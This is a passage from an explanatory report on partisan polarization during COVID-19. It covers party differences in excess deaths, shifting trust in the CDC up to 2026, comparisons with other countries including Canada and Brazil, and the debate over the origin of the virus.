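About 70% of the gap between the two extremes came from diseases other than COVID-19. Elder and O'Brian checked the secondary causes on the death records and found no sign that doctors had recorded COVID-19 deaths under other causes. The gap persisted after they adjusted for income, education, race and insurance, and when they compared people in the same county.

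These estimates are less certain than the table makes them look, because the respondents were only about 40 to 45 years old by 2021–22 and few of them had died. The extra risk of dying from other diseases is statistically significant for moderates and conservatives, but falls just short of significance for the very conservative. None of the differences in COVID-19 deaths is statistically significant. Moderates also died of other diseases more often than conservatives did, so the pattern could reflect unusually good health among the very liberal as much as poor health among conservatives. Elder and O'Brian describe their findings as purely descriptive. They suggest that falling trust in doctors among right-leaning Americans may contribute, but they have no data on whether trust fell before health worsened.

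This could weaken the vaccination explanation if the health gap was widening in 2021, because the model would then predict too few Republican deaths. A fixed gap would not affect Wallace and colleagues' results, since they measured each party against its own past. But a gradual decline in Republicans' health should also have raised their excess deaths in the first year, and it did not. The results also held when Wallace and colleagues allowed for a trend over time. The people in Add Health belong to the 25–64 group, in which the Florida and Ohio records showed no clear difference between the parties. The two studies therefore seem to have found separate problems, one among the old that began in mid-2021 and one in middle age that began earlier.

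### How many deaths party can account for

Wallace and colleagues' figures allow a rough count for Florida and Ohio. After vaccines opened to all adults, 111,779 people in the linked records died, 22.3% more than the model predicted, which implies a prediction of about 91,400. For the two parties' excess rates to average 22.3%, Republicans must have made up about 55% of those predicted deaths, or 49,900. If the Republicans' excess rate had been 7.7 points lower, about 3,800 fewer of them would have died in nine months (about 3,000 to 4,600, given the study's margin of error). Those 3,800 deaths are 30% of the Republicans' excess deaths in the period and under 4% of all deaths in the linked records.

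Extending this to the whole country requires the large assumption that other states resembled Ohio and Florida combined. About 2.85 million Americans died in 2019, and about 41% of adults are Republican or lean Republican. If the assumption holds, a gap of 7.7 points would mean roughly 67,000 extra Republican deaths between April and December 2021. The true number would be far smaller if most states were like Florida, and larger if most were like Ohio.

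A second estimate starts with preventable deaths among all unvaccinated adults. *Estimated preventable COVID-19-associated deaths due to non-vaccination in the United States* (Jia et al., 2023) compared death rates among vaccinated and unvaccinated adults, adjusting for age and date. It estimated that vaccination could have prevented at least 232,000 deaths among unvaccinated adults between the end of May 2021 and early September 2022. Republicans made up 60% of the unvaccinated in KFF's October 2021 poll. If Republicans had taken the vaccine at the Democrats' rate of about 90%, instead of 59%, about three-quarters of the unvaccinated Republicans would have had a dose. Assuming the preventable deaths were spread evenly among the unvaccinated, that would have saved about 105,000 people. This estimate covers fifteen months rather than nine, and it attributes the entire difference in vaccination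 to party, including whatever part was due to schooling or rural life.

A reasonable estimate is therefore tens of thousands of deaths, though the exact number is uncertain. Both calculations give less than a tenth of the 1.1 million Americans who had died of COVID-19 by May 2023. Deaths did follow party once people could choose to be vaccinated, which gives Van Bavel and colleagues some support, but this does not show that polarization was a major cause of the overall American death toll.

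The difference in deaths between the parties could understate the damage from party conflict. If that conflict delayed testing, weakened mask rules or kept the virus circulating, it killed Democrats as well as Republicans, and a comparison of the two would not detect those deaths. No study of individual voters can measure them, because that would require knowing how a less divided United States would have handled the pandemic.

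Better records could settle the narrower dispute over vaccines. States already keep registries of who has had which vaccine. In many more than two states, researchers would need to link these to voter files from before 2020, death certificates that list the cause, and records of each person's earlier illnesses and insurance. They could then compare Republicans and Democrats of the same age and health who had the same number of doses. If the gap in deaths disappeared, vaccination would explain it. If vaccinated Republicans still died more often than vaccinated Democrats, something else was harming them, and deaths from cancer or heart disease would help to show what. Researchers would still have to work out how many Republicans refused a vaccine because of their party, and how many would have refused it anyway.

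## Trust in public-health agencies since the pandemic

Early in the pandemic, most Republicans and most Democrats trusted the CDC. Republican trust fell sharply over the next few years, and Democratic trust has done the same since 2025. A health agency will struggle to warn the public effectively if half the country doubts it.

### How Republicans lost confidence in the CDC

Since 2003 Gallup has asked Americans how good a job federal agencies are doing. In every survey up to 2019, at least 60% rated the CDC excellent or good, except in 2014, the year of the Ebola scare, when 50% did. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) reports that the share of Republicans giving the CDC a good rating fell from 70% in 2019 to 16% in 2021. The CDC's overall rating dropped 24 points over the same two years, more than any other agency's in Gallup's surveys.

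KFF (2026) found that 90% of Republicans trusted the CDC for information about the coronavirus in 2020, but by 2023 only about 40% trusted it for information about vaccines.

Gallup did not ask its question in 2020, so its figures cannot separate the effect of the pandemic from that of Biden replacing Trump. Other agencies offer a rough comparison, because Republicans also became less favourable to them under Biden. In 2022 Gallup found a partisan gap of about 30 points for most agencies and 41 for the CDC. Much, but not all, of the CDC's gap was therefore typical of a federal agency under a Democratic president.

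*Political Polarization During Disease Outbreaks* (McMurtry and Cheu, 2026) analyzed 170 polls and found the parties far more divided over COVID-19 than over earlier outbreaks. After adjusting for differences between the surveys, it estimated that COVID-19 added 20 points to the partisan gap in concern about infection (95% interval 12 to 28) and 26 points to the gap in vaccine hesitancy (7 to 45). The second estimate is much less certain, partly because 71% of the vaccine polls were about COVID-19, leaving few about earlier outbreaks for comparison.

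Americans were already growing more partisan before 2020, so some increase in division was likely anyway. In WashU's *Polarization around vaccine hesitancy was 12 times greater than past outbreaks*, McMurtry said that gradual separation could not explain so large a jump. Her estimates of the division range from 1.1 to 14.9 times the earlier trend, and the lowest would barely exceed it. McMurtry and Cheu conclude that such division may be preventable, since most outbreaks did not cause it, but the polls cannot show what would have prevented it.

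### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

After Kennedy became health secretary in early 2025, he replaced much of the CDC's leadership and narrowed its vaccine recommendations. In January 2026 the administration removed the hepatitis B, flu and COVID-19 shots from its list of vaccines recommended for all children, leaving families to decide with a doctor.

*One Year In* (2026), by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, reports the largest change in trust. The pollsters interviewed national samples of 3,343 adults on 10–31 March 2025 and 2,205 between 19 March and 1 April 2026, and counted those who trusted the CDC's recommendations to improve health "a great deal" or "somewhat". Overall trust stayed between 74% and 78% from 2022 to 2025, then dropped to 50% in 2026. Between the 2025 and 2026 polls, trust fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats and from 77% to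 47% among independents, but rose slightly among Republicans, from 63% to 67%.

KFF's February 2026 results show a smaller fall. KFF interviewed 1,426 adults on 13–20 January, and 47% said they trusted the CDC at least "a fair amount" to provide reliable vaccine information. Democrats were still more trusting than Republicans, by 55% to 43%, as CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes* reports.

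The table shows these polls alongside Gallup's. A negative gap means Republicans were more favourable. KFF asked about vaccine information in every survey shown except the last, when it asked about health information in general.

| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC does an excellent or good job (Gallup) | 2024 | 65% | 19% | 46 |
| | September 2025 | 34% | 29% | 5 |
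| | September 2026 | 20% | 32% | −12 |
| Trusts CDC health recommendations (Harvard and de Beaumont) | March 2025 | 92% | 63% | 29 |
| | March 2026 | 34% | 67% | −33 |
| Trusts CDC for reliable information (KFF) | September 2023 | 88% | 40% | 48 |
| | April 2025 | 70% | 51% | 19 |
| | September 2025 | 64% | 39% | 25 |
| | January 2026 | 55% | 43% | 12 |
| | July 2026 | 58% | 49% | 9 |

Democrats lost a great deal of trust in all three series, but Republicans overtook them in only two. Question wording may explain part of the difference. A Democrat could consider the CDC's data reliable and still reject recommendations that Kennedy's appointees had approved. Sampling error also matters, since only about 600 people answered Gallup's CDC question in 2026. It is safer to say that Democrats' large lead in trust has disappeared than that Republicans now trust the agency much more than Democrats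 do.

### Control of the agency, or what the agency does?

One explanation is that people trust an agency when their own party runs it. Under Trump in 2019, Republicans rated most agencies higher than Democrats did, while Democrats gave the higher ratings under Biden, according to Federal Times (2022). The parties switched again in 2025. Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* reports that Democrats' ratings fell that year for nearly every agency. The overall ratings of the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the CIA fell further than the CDC's, although neither agency gives advice on vaccines.

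Control of the presidency does not fully explain these ratings, however, because opinion of the CDC has not returned to where it stood in 2019, when Trump was also president. The rating among Republicans has recovered only 16 of the 54 points it lost between 2019 and 2021. The rating among Democrats is far below its 2019 level, which must have been around 60% to produce an overall rating of 64%. Evidently, a majority of Democrats could approve of the CDC under Trump when they had no objection to its work.

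The timing also suggests that the agency's conduct mattered. Harvard and de Beaumont began their 2025 poll seven weeks after Trump took office, and it found that 92% of Democrats still trusted the CDC's recommendations. KFF found lower trust among Democrats a few weeks later, so the decline may have begun that spring. Republicans' trust rose to 51% in KFF's polls by April 2025, as WYDaily (2025) reported, but Audacy's *Trust in the CDC is at its lowest in 5 years* put it at 39% that September, under the same president and health secretary.

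In KFF's January poll, 53% said the new vaccine schedule made them trust federal health agencies less, according to the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary* (2026). Democrats' trust in the CDC had fallen 9 points since September. But people are poor judges of why their opinions change, and someone who already disliked Kennedy could easily give the schedule as the reason for their distrust. Only about half of adults had heard at least something about the change.

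In another poll, trust in federal recommendations for childhood vaccines fell between June 2025 and early March 2026, from 81% to 66% among Democrats and from 69% to 63% among Republicans, according to CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines*. Only 8% of respondents trusted the CDC more than the American Academy of Pediatrics, which now publishes its own vaccine advice, while 35% trusted the academy more. Even if everyone in that 8% were a Republican, they would make up only about a quarter of the party, so most Republicans do not trust the agency their side controls more than an independent body of doctors.

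Party still affects how people judge what an agency does. The de Beaumont Foundation reports that 65% of Republicans but only 18% of Democrats support a shorter childhood vaccine schedule. Its questions about diet come close to a test of this effect. Large majorities of both parties support the government's new advice to limit sugar and highly processed food (94% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats) and to eat more protein (92% and 79%). Yet 83% of Republicans and only 37% of Democrats support the changes to the food pyramid as a whole. Some Democrats may have objected to the advice on beef and whole milk, which 44% of Democrats supported. Others probably opposed the package because they recognised it as the administration's.

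A change of president moves the parties in opposite directions, which explains much of the reversal. But both parties also rate the CDC far lower than they did in Trump's first term, and the agency's own conduct, first in the pandemic and then under Kennedy, is a more likely cause of that decline. To separate the two causes, researchers could show randomly chosen groups the same recommendation, attributed to the CDC under different presidents.

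### How the gap reached people's own doctors

Party now predicts trust even in people's own doctors, who have little to do with the CDC. *Partisanship and Trust in Personal Doctors* (O'Brian and Kent, 2025) compared a 2013 survey with one commissioned for the study in 2022. In 2013 Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to trust their doctor "a great deal", but by 2022 Democrats were 12 points more likely to do so. The partisan gap in confidence in medicine as a whole grew from zero in 2019 to nearly 26 points in 2022.

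O'Brian and Kent think the pandemic was largely responsible for the partisan gap in confidence in medicine. A long-running national survey asks about confidence in nine institutions outside government, including the press, organised religion and the military. Medicine was the only one in which Republicans and Democrats still had similar confidence throughout the 2010s, and the gap appeared in 2021. Other changes may also have contributed. People without degrees, who trust doctors less, moved towards the Republicans over the decade, though adjusting for education reduced the gap only modestly. Republicans and Democrats also diverged in how much they trusted their neighbours, which medical advice cannot explain.

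O'Brian and Kent tested whether talk about COVID-19 could affect people's trust in their own doctors, using an experiment with about 1,000 people recruited online. Two weeks after a first survey, half of them saw a real headline in which Trump called Fauci a Democrat. Trump voters who saw the headline reported less trust in their own doctors than Trump voters who did not, while Biden voters who saw it reported more than Biden voters who did not. The experiment shows that linking one famous doctor to a party can affect opinions of other doctors, but they did not measure how long the effect lasted.

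They also tested whether patients prefer a doctor who shares their politics. Each of 1,150 people chose twice between two imaginary dermatologists, whose patient ratings, distance, medical school, race, sex and party varied at random. Calling a dermatologist a Democrat rather than a Republican made Democrats more likely to choose that doctor and Republicans less likely, and the two effects added up to 28 percentage points. For women and for Black and Hispanic people among the Democrats, a shared party mattered at least as much as a shared sex or race.

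In a second experiment, O'Brian and Kent told 777 people about one of two real websites, either Zocdoc, a general directory of doctors, or a directory of conservative professionals. The most conservative people were about as willing to seek care through the conservative directory as the most liberal were through Zocdoc. Liberals disliked the conservative directory more strongly than conservatives liked it. Learning that conservative doctors existed did not raise conservatives' trust in doctors generally. Few conservatives took part, and real patients rarely see a doctor's party listed.

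In July 2026, KFF found that 86% of adults, including large majorities of both parties, still trusted their own doctor at least a fair amount for health information. That is a lower bar than trusting a doctor "a great deal", so the finding is consistent with lower figures on that measure. But in surveys from 2022 and 2023, about three in ten Republicans said the pandemic had reduced their trust in their own doctors, according to *Polarization, the Pandemic, and Public Trust in Health System Actors*. Lower trust may also affect whether people seek care. In *The political polarization of health outcomes in the U.S*, Sides (2026) describes research by Elder and O'Brian, who found that conservatives die younger. In their 2024 poll, Republicans were less likely than Democrats to say they would see a doctor about chest pain.

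### What the parties still agree on

Most people in both parties want schools to require vaccination. In the 2026 Harvard and de Beaumont poll, 91% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans supported a requirement. Overall support was 77%, almost unchanged since 2021. According to KFF, at least three-quarters of each party are confident that the polio vaccine and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine are safe. The parties divide far more over the COVID-19 vaccine for children, which 79% of Democrats but only 28% of Republicans consider safe.

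Support for older vaccines does not seem to depend on the CDC's current standing. Democrats stopped trusting the agency's recommendations within a year but kept supporting the vaccines it used to recommend. Support does show some signs of weakening. The share of adults who call childhood vaccines "very safe" fell from 70% in 2022 to 57% in 2026, though it was only 54% in 2019, before the pandemic.

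State and local health departments have also kept more trust than the CDC. In spring 2026, 70% of adults trusted their local health department's recommendations and 66% trusted their state's, compared with 50% for the CDC. The local and state figures had still fallen by 12 to 14 points in a year. People trust politicians less than health departments. In July, KFF found that only 38% trusted "state government officials" for health information (50% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans).

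### What this means for a body that issues warnings

With no national agency that both parties trust, the official health advice Americans get increasingly depends on where they live. According to KFF (2026), many states, most of them Democratic, no longer tie their vaccine policies to the CDC's recommendations, and some have formed their own health alliances. Republican-led Idaho and Florida have moved to reduce school vaccine requirements. Having rival advisers gives people a source they believe and preserves expertise that a president might discard. But in an epidemic, those advisers could give neighbouring states opposite instructions.

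Any agency that warns about a contested danger, including one from AI, would face the same problem if each new president could replace its leaders and rewrite its advice. Legal independence would help only if people believed in it. According to KFF (2026), fewer than half of the people in either party are confident that the CDC can act without outside interference. Career scientists can also be drawn into party conflict, as when Trump called Fauci a Democrat while Fauci was working for Trump's administration.

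An agency could publish its evidence separately from its policy advice, so that people who reject the advice can still accept the facts. It would also need to earn trust before an emergency, because Republicans' confidence in the CDC did not return when their party regained control of it. A new AI agency would start from a weak position because majorities of Americans have little or no trust in federal information about elections, foreign affairs or the environment, according to the Associated Press' *Mistrust of US government information is rising across major issues* (2026). Someone who distrusts the CDC can still ask a family doctor about a vaccine, but few people know anyone they could ask whether an AI system is dangerous.

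## How far other countries divided

Most surveys suggest that other countries divided less by party than the United States did, even though their experts gave similar advice. Expert advice alone was therefore probably not enough to split the United States. But one large experiment suggests that people in other countries would have divided just as readily if their politicians had given them reason to.

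### Evidence that the United States was unusual

Stroebe, vanDellen and colleagues (2021), in *Politicization of COVID-19 health-protective behaviors in the United States*, surveyed 10,923 people in the United States and 51,986 in 114 other countries between March and July 2020. They asked people to place themselves on a left-to-right economic scale, then correlated their positions with what they did and believed about the virus. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means people further to the right scored lower.

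| Belief or behaviour | United States | 114 other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Expects to catch the virus | −0.19 | −0.08 |
| Washes hands more, avoids crowds and isolates | −0.23 | 0.02 |
| Wears a mask in public | −0.28 | 0.04 |
| Thinks a mask protects the wearer | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Would take a vaccine | −0.32 | −0.07 |

Outside the United States, people on the right were slightly more likely to wear masks. Even the American correlations were modest. The correlation between political position and mask-wearing was −0.28, so political position accounted for roughly 8% of the variation (the square of the correlation).

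An average across 114 countries could hide deep divisions if the right was more careful in some countries and less careful in others, so the team looked separately at Spain, Romania, the Netherlands, Indonesia, Greece, Serbia and Canada. The American correlations were the largest, although several in Serbia and Canada were similar. Many respondents were volunteers recruited through social media and academic networks, so they did not represent their countries. An economic scale may also misclassify people whose conservatism is mainly about religion or nation.

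Surveys like this one depend on people admitting that they broke the rules. In *Ideology and compliance with health guidelines during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Becher, Stegmueller and colleagues (2021) tried to get round this by surveying 11,000 people in nine countries with a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without anyone knowing who admitted it.

*Unmasking the truth* used this method to study mask-wearing in Bangladesh, Kenya and Nigeria. Interviewers read half the respondents, chosen at random, a list of four harmless activities, such as listening to the radio, and asked only how many they had done in the past week. The other half heard the same list plus a fifth activity, going without a mask in public. Someone who answers "three" does not reveal which three. Because the split was random, both halves should have done the same number of harmless activities on average.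 If the average answers were 2.1 for the shorter list and 2.5 for the longer one, the difference of 0.4 would mean that about 40% of people had gone without a mask.

The secrecy makes the estimates less precise. With about 1,200 respondents in a country and answers with a standard deviation of 1, a comparison of the left-leaning half with the right-leaning half would have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points, so the list experiment could easily miss a moderate gap. Becher and colleagues also asked directly about a range of precautions. They concluded that ideology played an "outsized role" in the United States and no comparable role in most of the other countries. *Comparative experimental evidence on compliance with social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), the first version of their paper, reported ideological gaps in the United States and New Zealand but none in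 the European countries.

*Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* (Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys from March and December 2020, which found the most polarization in the United States. The researchers also tested whether people were reasoning their way to their party's position. If so, the best reasoners should have been the most divided, because they are better at finding arguments for their own side. The surveys showed no sign of this in March and only some in December. In all three countries, and across party lines, better reasoners held fewer false beliefs about the virus. The researchers suspect that Americans were divided more by where they got their news than by this kind of reasoning.

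The best samples come from Pew Research Center's *Partisanship Colors Views of COVID-19 Handling Across Advanced Economies*, a survey of 24,525 adults in 19 countries in the first half of 2022. In the United States, 64% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans thought being vaccinated was very important to being a good member of society. This 44-point gap was the largest of the 19 countries.

The American figure is not strictly comparable with the others. In the United States, Pew compared supporters of two opposing parties, but elsewhere it compared supporters of the governing parties with everyone else, including people who support no party. That probably makes the other gaps look smaller. A comparison of left and right avoids this problem, and the United States still had the widest gap, at 46 points. Some other countries were more divided over whether the pandemic had shown the strengths of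 their political system. Democrats were 23 points more likely than Republicans to think it had, whereas the equivalent gap was 55 points in Poland and 59 in Greece.

### How readily people divide when politicians take sides

Flores, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies*, argue that Americans are not exceptional. In August 2020 they surveyed 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person read either a strict plan with an 18-month lockdown or a milder one with a six-month lockdown. The researchers randomly attributed the plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts including the WHO. People rated the plan from −3 (strongly oppose) to 3 (strongly support).

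Liberals' average support for a plan was 1.05 if liberal politicians had proposed it and 0.66 if conservative politicians had. Conservatives' average support was 0.93 for a plan from conservative politicians and 0.66 for one from liberal politicians. Each side therefore supported its own politicians' plans more than the other side did, by 0.39 points for liberal plans and 0.27 points for conservative ones.

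The two gaps add up to 0.66, which measures how far politicians' cues divided people. In the team's statistical model, the figure is 0.63. The American effect was not significantly larger than this average. The effect was largest in Sweden (1.13) and Italy (1.05), and was indistinguishable from zero in the United Kingdom (0.04).

Plans from experts scored 0.99 and plans from a coalition 0.93, about the same as plans from a person's own side (1.00), while plans from the rival side scored 0.66. An expert's name therefore avoided the drop that came with a rival's name, but it made a plan no more popular than a friendly politician's name did. These averages differ by at most about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and people didn't have to give anything up to support an imaginary lockdown.

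Cues can also have a much larger effect. Around the November 2020 election, Flores and colleagues asked 2,463 of the Americans about plans for sharing vaccines with other countries. Attributing a plan to Trump and the Republicans or to Biden and the Democrats had an effect of 2.60, about four times the average in the first experiment. The topic had changed as well as the timing, so it is unclear how much the election contributed.

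The experiment is compatible with the surveys because Stroebe, Becher, Pennycook and Pew measured how divided people already were, while Flores and colleagues measured how readily people would divide if politicians took sides. Sweden had the largest cue effect of the seven countries and the widest difference between people's feelings towards their own side's politicians and their rivals'. Yet in 2022 it was one of only three countries in Pew's survey, with Singapore and Malaysia, where most people felt their society was more united than before the pandemic. It seems that Swedes could readily have divided over COVID-19 but did so less than Americans.

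### Where conservatives were more cautious

In a study of 27 countries, people with more traditional values tended to take more precautions against COVID-19. Samore, Fessler and colleagues (2023), in *Greater traditionalism predicts COVID-19 precautionary behaviors across 27 societies*, asked 7,844 people how much they valued their society's traditions and respect for authority, and which precautions they took. The average correlation was 0.19, and the link was positive and statistically significant in 16 of the countries. This is evidence against the idea that conservatives dislike public-health rules more than liberals do, whatever their leaders say.

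CIDRAP's *Traditional values closely linked to following COVID-19 precautions, except in US* calls the United States an outlier and gives the number of countries as 21, which is the count after the researchers adjusted for five attitudes, including distrust of scientists and the belief that precautions threatened personal liberty or the economy. Politics could turn traditional people against precautions through these same attitudes, so the adjusted count is closer to what traditional people might have done without such conflicts. The unadjusted count of 16 is a better guide to what they did.

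CIDRAP lists the United States, Canada, Poland, Austria and Indonesia as the countries where the link was weakest, and China, India, the Philippines, Chile and Italy as those where it was strongest. Samore and colleagues warn against comparing countries closely, because traditions differ so much between societies and none of the samples was representative.

An earlier American study by some of the same researchers, *Of pathogens and party lines*, looked at social conservatism within each party. More socially conservative Democrats took more precautions, but there was no such link among Republicans. If conservative values themselves made people careless, socially conservative Democrats should have taken fewer precautions than other Democrats.

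In Hungary, Poland and France, Pew found that people on the right were more likely than people on the left to think vaccination very important. Hungary and Poland had right-wing governments at the time, and in all 19 countries supporters of the governing parties were keener on vaccination than everyone else. France had a centrist president, so it fits this pattern less well.

In Israel, support for COVID-19 measures may have shifted from right to left when the government changed. McLamore, Syropoulos and colleagues (2022) note in *Trust in scientific information mediates associations between conservatism and coronavirus responses* that the left opposed the strict lockdowns and ban on mass protests imposed by the right-wing prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu. By the time of Pew's survey he was out of office, and Israelis on the left were more likely than those on the right to call vaccination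 very important. This evidence is only suggestive, because it compares attitudes to lockdowns with attitudes to vaccines.

Some European countries were divided about as deeply as the United States, but the group on one side was smaller. Only 24% of Germans who liked Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing populist party, thought vaccination was very important, compared with 64% of those who disliked the party. That 40-point gap is close to the American one, but the AfD won only about a tenth of the vote in 2021, whereas the two American parties are nearly equal in size. A German chancellor could therefore fail to persuade AfD voters and still have most of the country's support.

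### Canada, where party leaders agreed early

Canada reported its first case on 15 January 2020, five days before the United States. *Novel Coronavirus, Old Partisanship* (Pickup, Stecula and van der Linden, 2020) reports that Trump, prominent Republicans and conservative media at first dismissed the danger, while Canadian politicians of all parties mostly agreed on the response.

Agreement among leaders was not enough to keep Canadian voters fully united. Pennycook and colleagues found less polarization in Canada than in the United States, but by July 2020 some of the correlations that Stroebe and colleagues measured in Canada were already similar to the American ones. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which supporters of the governing Liberal Party followed COVID-19 guidelines more than supporters of the Conservatives or the populist People's Party did. In 2022, Pew found that 80% of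 Liberal supporters considered vaccination very important, compared with 51% of other Canadians. The share of Canadians who thought the pandemic had left their country more divided had risen steadily since 2020.

Some of Canada's division may have come from the United States. Stroebe and colleagues included Canada among their comparison countries partly because Canadians see so much American political news. Canada's COVID-19 rules may also have caused opposition. When Pew's survey began in February 2022, people were protesting a requirement that truck drivers be vaccinated before entering Canada.

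Tweets provide a little more evidence for the second explanation. Yang and colleagues found that two peaks in Canadian polarization over lockdowns, in October 2020, coincided with protests against mask rules in Toronto and Calgary. Another peak, over masks, came when the national public health agency recommended wearing them. In the United States, several peaks instead followed statements by Trump or Biden. The study covered only tweets in English, which leaves out much of Quebec, and a peak's timing does not show what caused it. Still, the Canadian case gives some support to Macedo and Lee, since opposition to the measures grew there without a national leader who dismissed the virus from the start.

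### Brazil, where the president dismissed the danger

Brazil's right-wing president, Jair Bolsonaro, rejected the advice of scientists and the WHO, called for looser distancing and encouraged people to defy lockdowns. *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality* (Lima, Costa and colleagues, 2024) compared his share of the vote in each municipality with excess deaths there, measured as a percentage of the monthly average for 2015 to 2019.

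In Brazilian municipalities, each extra percentage point of Bolsonaro's first-round vote in 2018 was associated with excess deaths about 0.6 percentage points higher at the peaks of both 2020 and 2021, after adjusting for poverty, the number of health facilities, the share of Pentecostal Christians and other factors. A municipality where he won 60% would be expected to have excess deaths about 12 points higher than a similar one where he won 40%. Vaccine refusal can't explain the link in 2020, because vaccines weren't yet available.

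The result does less to explain who died. Without links between neighbouring municipalities, the model accounted for only 2% of the variation at the first peak and 4% at the second, even with all the other factors included. Chance probably explains some of the rest, because many municipalities are small. In a town that normally has three deaths a month, one extra death is an excess of 33%. The ecological fallacy applies here too, since municipal totals do not show whether the people who died were Bolsonaro's voters.

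Lima and colleagues also summarise research that comes closer to showing Bolsonaro's influence. Ajzenman and colleagues found that his words and actions substantially reduced social distancing. Seara-Morais and colleagues found lower vaccine uptake where more people had voted for him, though this study also compares places.

Bolsonaro's supporters seem to have stayed loyal despite the deaths. Lima and colleagues found that his support held up in the 2022 election, which he narrowly lost, and suggest that affective polarization may explain their loyalty. Beramendi and Rodden's model would predict this, since voters who feel far from the other party will forgive their own a great deal. But of the seven countries in Flores and colleagues' experiment, Brazil had the smallest difference in people's feelings towards the two sides' politicians. Feelings about politicians may differ from feelings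 about their voters, and online samples may miss many Brazilians. Even so, this result makes it harder to argue that a country's response to a disease can divide only if partisan hatred is unusually strong.

### What explains the differences

The positions leaders took are the best single explanation for how countries divided. Supporters of a governing party usually backed the precautions their government promoted. But in the United States under Trump and Brazil under Bolsonaro, the president cast doubt on precautions, so people loyal to the government were less inclined to take them. The experiment shows how leaders can have this effect, since the same plan lost support when a rival politician proposed it. The explanation also fits American evidence that the way conservative television presenters described the danger affected how soon their viewers took precautions.

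Attitudes to science may also have mattered. In McLamore and colleagues' comparison of 19 countries, people who trusted scientific information about the virus followed more precautions almost everywhere. But the United States, Canada and Indonesia were the only countries where conservatives complied less because they trusted that information less. The team compares this with climate scepticism, which Hornsey and colleagues found had no significant link with conservatism in about three-quarters of the countries they studied. The link was strongest in the United States.

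American conservatives may therefore have been more inclined to doubt scientists even before COVID-19. This would help explain why Trump's message succeeded, and perhaps why some Canadians were receptive to similar messages. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Republicans and Democrats had similar confidence in medicine until the pandemic.

Studies with different samples and questions agree that the United States was among the most divided rich countries, so that finding is fairly certain. The cause is much less certain. The United States had Trump as president, but it also differs from most democracies in its two-party system, its media and its earlier disputes over science. Researchers could not assign leaders to countries at random, and with only a few dozen countries to compare, many of them with volunteer samples, no study can separate these influences reliably.

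Governments in many countries closed schools and businesses on expert advice without producing a partisan gap as wide as the American one, so the advice alone cannot explain that gap. This weakens one version of the case against experts, but Macedo and Lee could still be right that closures and mandates strained societies in other ways. In the median country in Pew's survey, 61% of people thought the pandemic had left their society more divided, and in the Netherlands and Germany about eight in ten did.

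## The dispute over the origin of the virus

Nobody has established how SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, first infected people. One hypothesis is natural spillover, in which the virus passed to people from an animal, perhaps one on sale at the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan. The other is a laboratory accident, in which a researcher caught the virus while collecting or studying bat viruses, most likely at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In that case, the virus could have been natural or altered by scientists.

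### Evidence for an animal source

The best evidence for a market origin is where the first known patients lived. Michael Worobey and colleagues mapped the homes of 155 people who fell ill in December 2019 and found that the homes clustered around the market, even those of people with no known link to it. Traders there sold live wild mammals, including raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus and pass it on. After the authorities closed the market on 1 January 2020, Chinese investigators swabbed its stalls and drains. Positive swabs were most common in the part where traders had sold live animals, and Alexander Crits-Christoph and colleagues later found raccoon-dog DNA in some of the positive swabs.

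The map could mislead if doctors looked hardest for cases near the market. Worobey's team replies that patients without a link to the market lived closer to it than those with one, as expected if the virus had spread from the market into the neighbourhood. A more serious gap is that none of the 457 animal samples from the market tested positive. The traders' raccoon dogs were gone before anyone could test them, so their DNA shows that they had been there but not that they were infected.

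### Evidence for a laboratory accident

People who suspect a laboratory accident point first to where the outbreak began. Wuhan has a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses, but the closest known relatives of SARS-CoV-2 live in bats in southern China and Laos, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Scientists in Wuhan did some of this research at a lower level of biosafety than many foreign researchers consider acceptable. In 2004, the original SARS virus escaped from a Beijing laboratory and infected several people.

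The virus also has a furin cleavage site, a short stretch of its surface protein that human enzymes can cut, which helps the virus enter cells. None of its known close relatives has one, though more distant coronaviruses have evolved similar sites naturally. In 2018 the Wuhan institute joined EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, in a grant proposal that included putting such sites into SARS-like viruses. The American defence research agency rejected the proposal, and nobody has shown that the work went ahead.

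The main weakness of this hypothesis is that nobody has identified a virus in a Wuhan laboratory that could have become SARS-CoV-2. The closest one the institute has disclosed shares about 96% of its genome with SARS-CoV-2. Since the genome has about 30,000 letters, the two viruses differ at roughly 1,200, and that many differences would take decades to evolve naturally.

China holds much of the missing evidence. The WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail on the animals in Wuhan's markets, and information about research and safety in the city's laboratories. According to the WHO, China has not supplied them. In its June 2025 report, the group judged that the available evidence favoured an animal source, but said it could neither investigate a laboratory accident properly nor rule one out. Not all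 of the group's 27 members accepted these conclusions; one resigned, and three others asked the WHO to remove their names from the report.

The public evidence better supports spillover, because the market data concern the first known cases, while most of the evidence for an accident concerns what could have happened. A single laboratory notebook or stored animal sample could reverse that judgment or settle the matter.

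### How the question divided the parties

In February 2020 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, suggested that the virus might have come from a Wuhan laboratory, and several newspapers treated this as a conspiracy theory. On 19 February, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". Peter Daszak, the president of EcoHealth Alliance, had organised the letter without disclosing in it that his organisation had worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. *The Lancet* added a fuller disclosure in June 2021.

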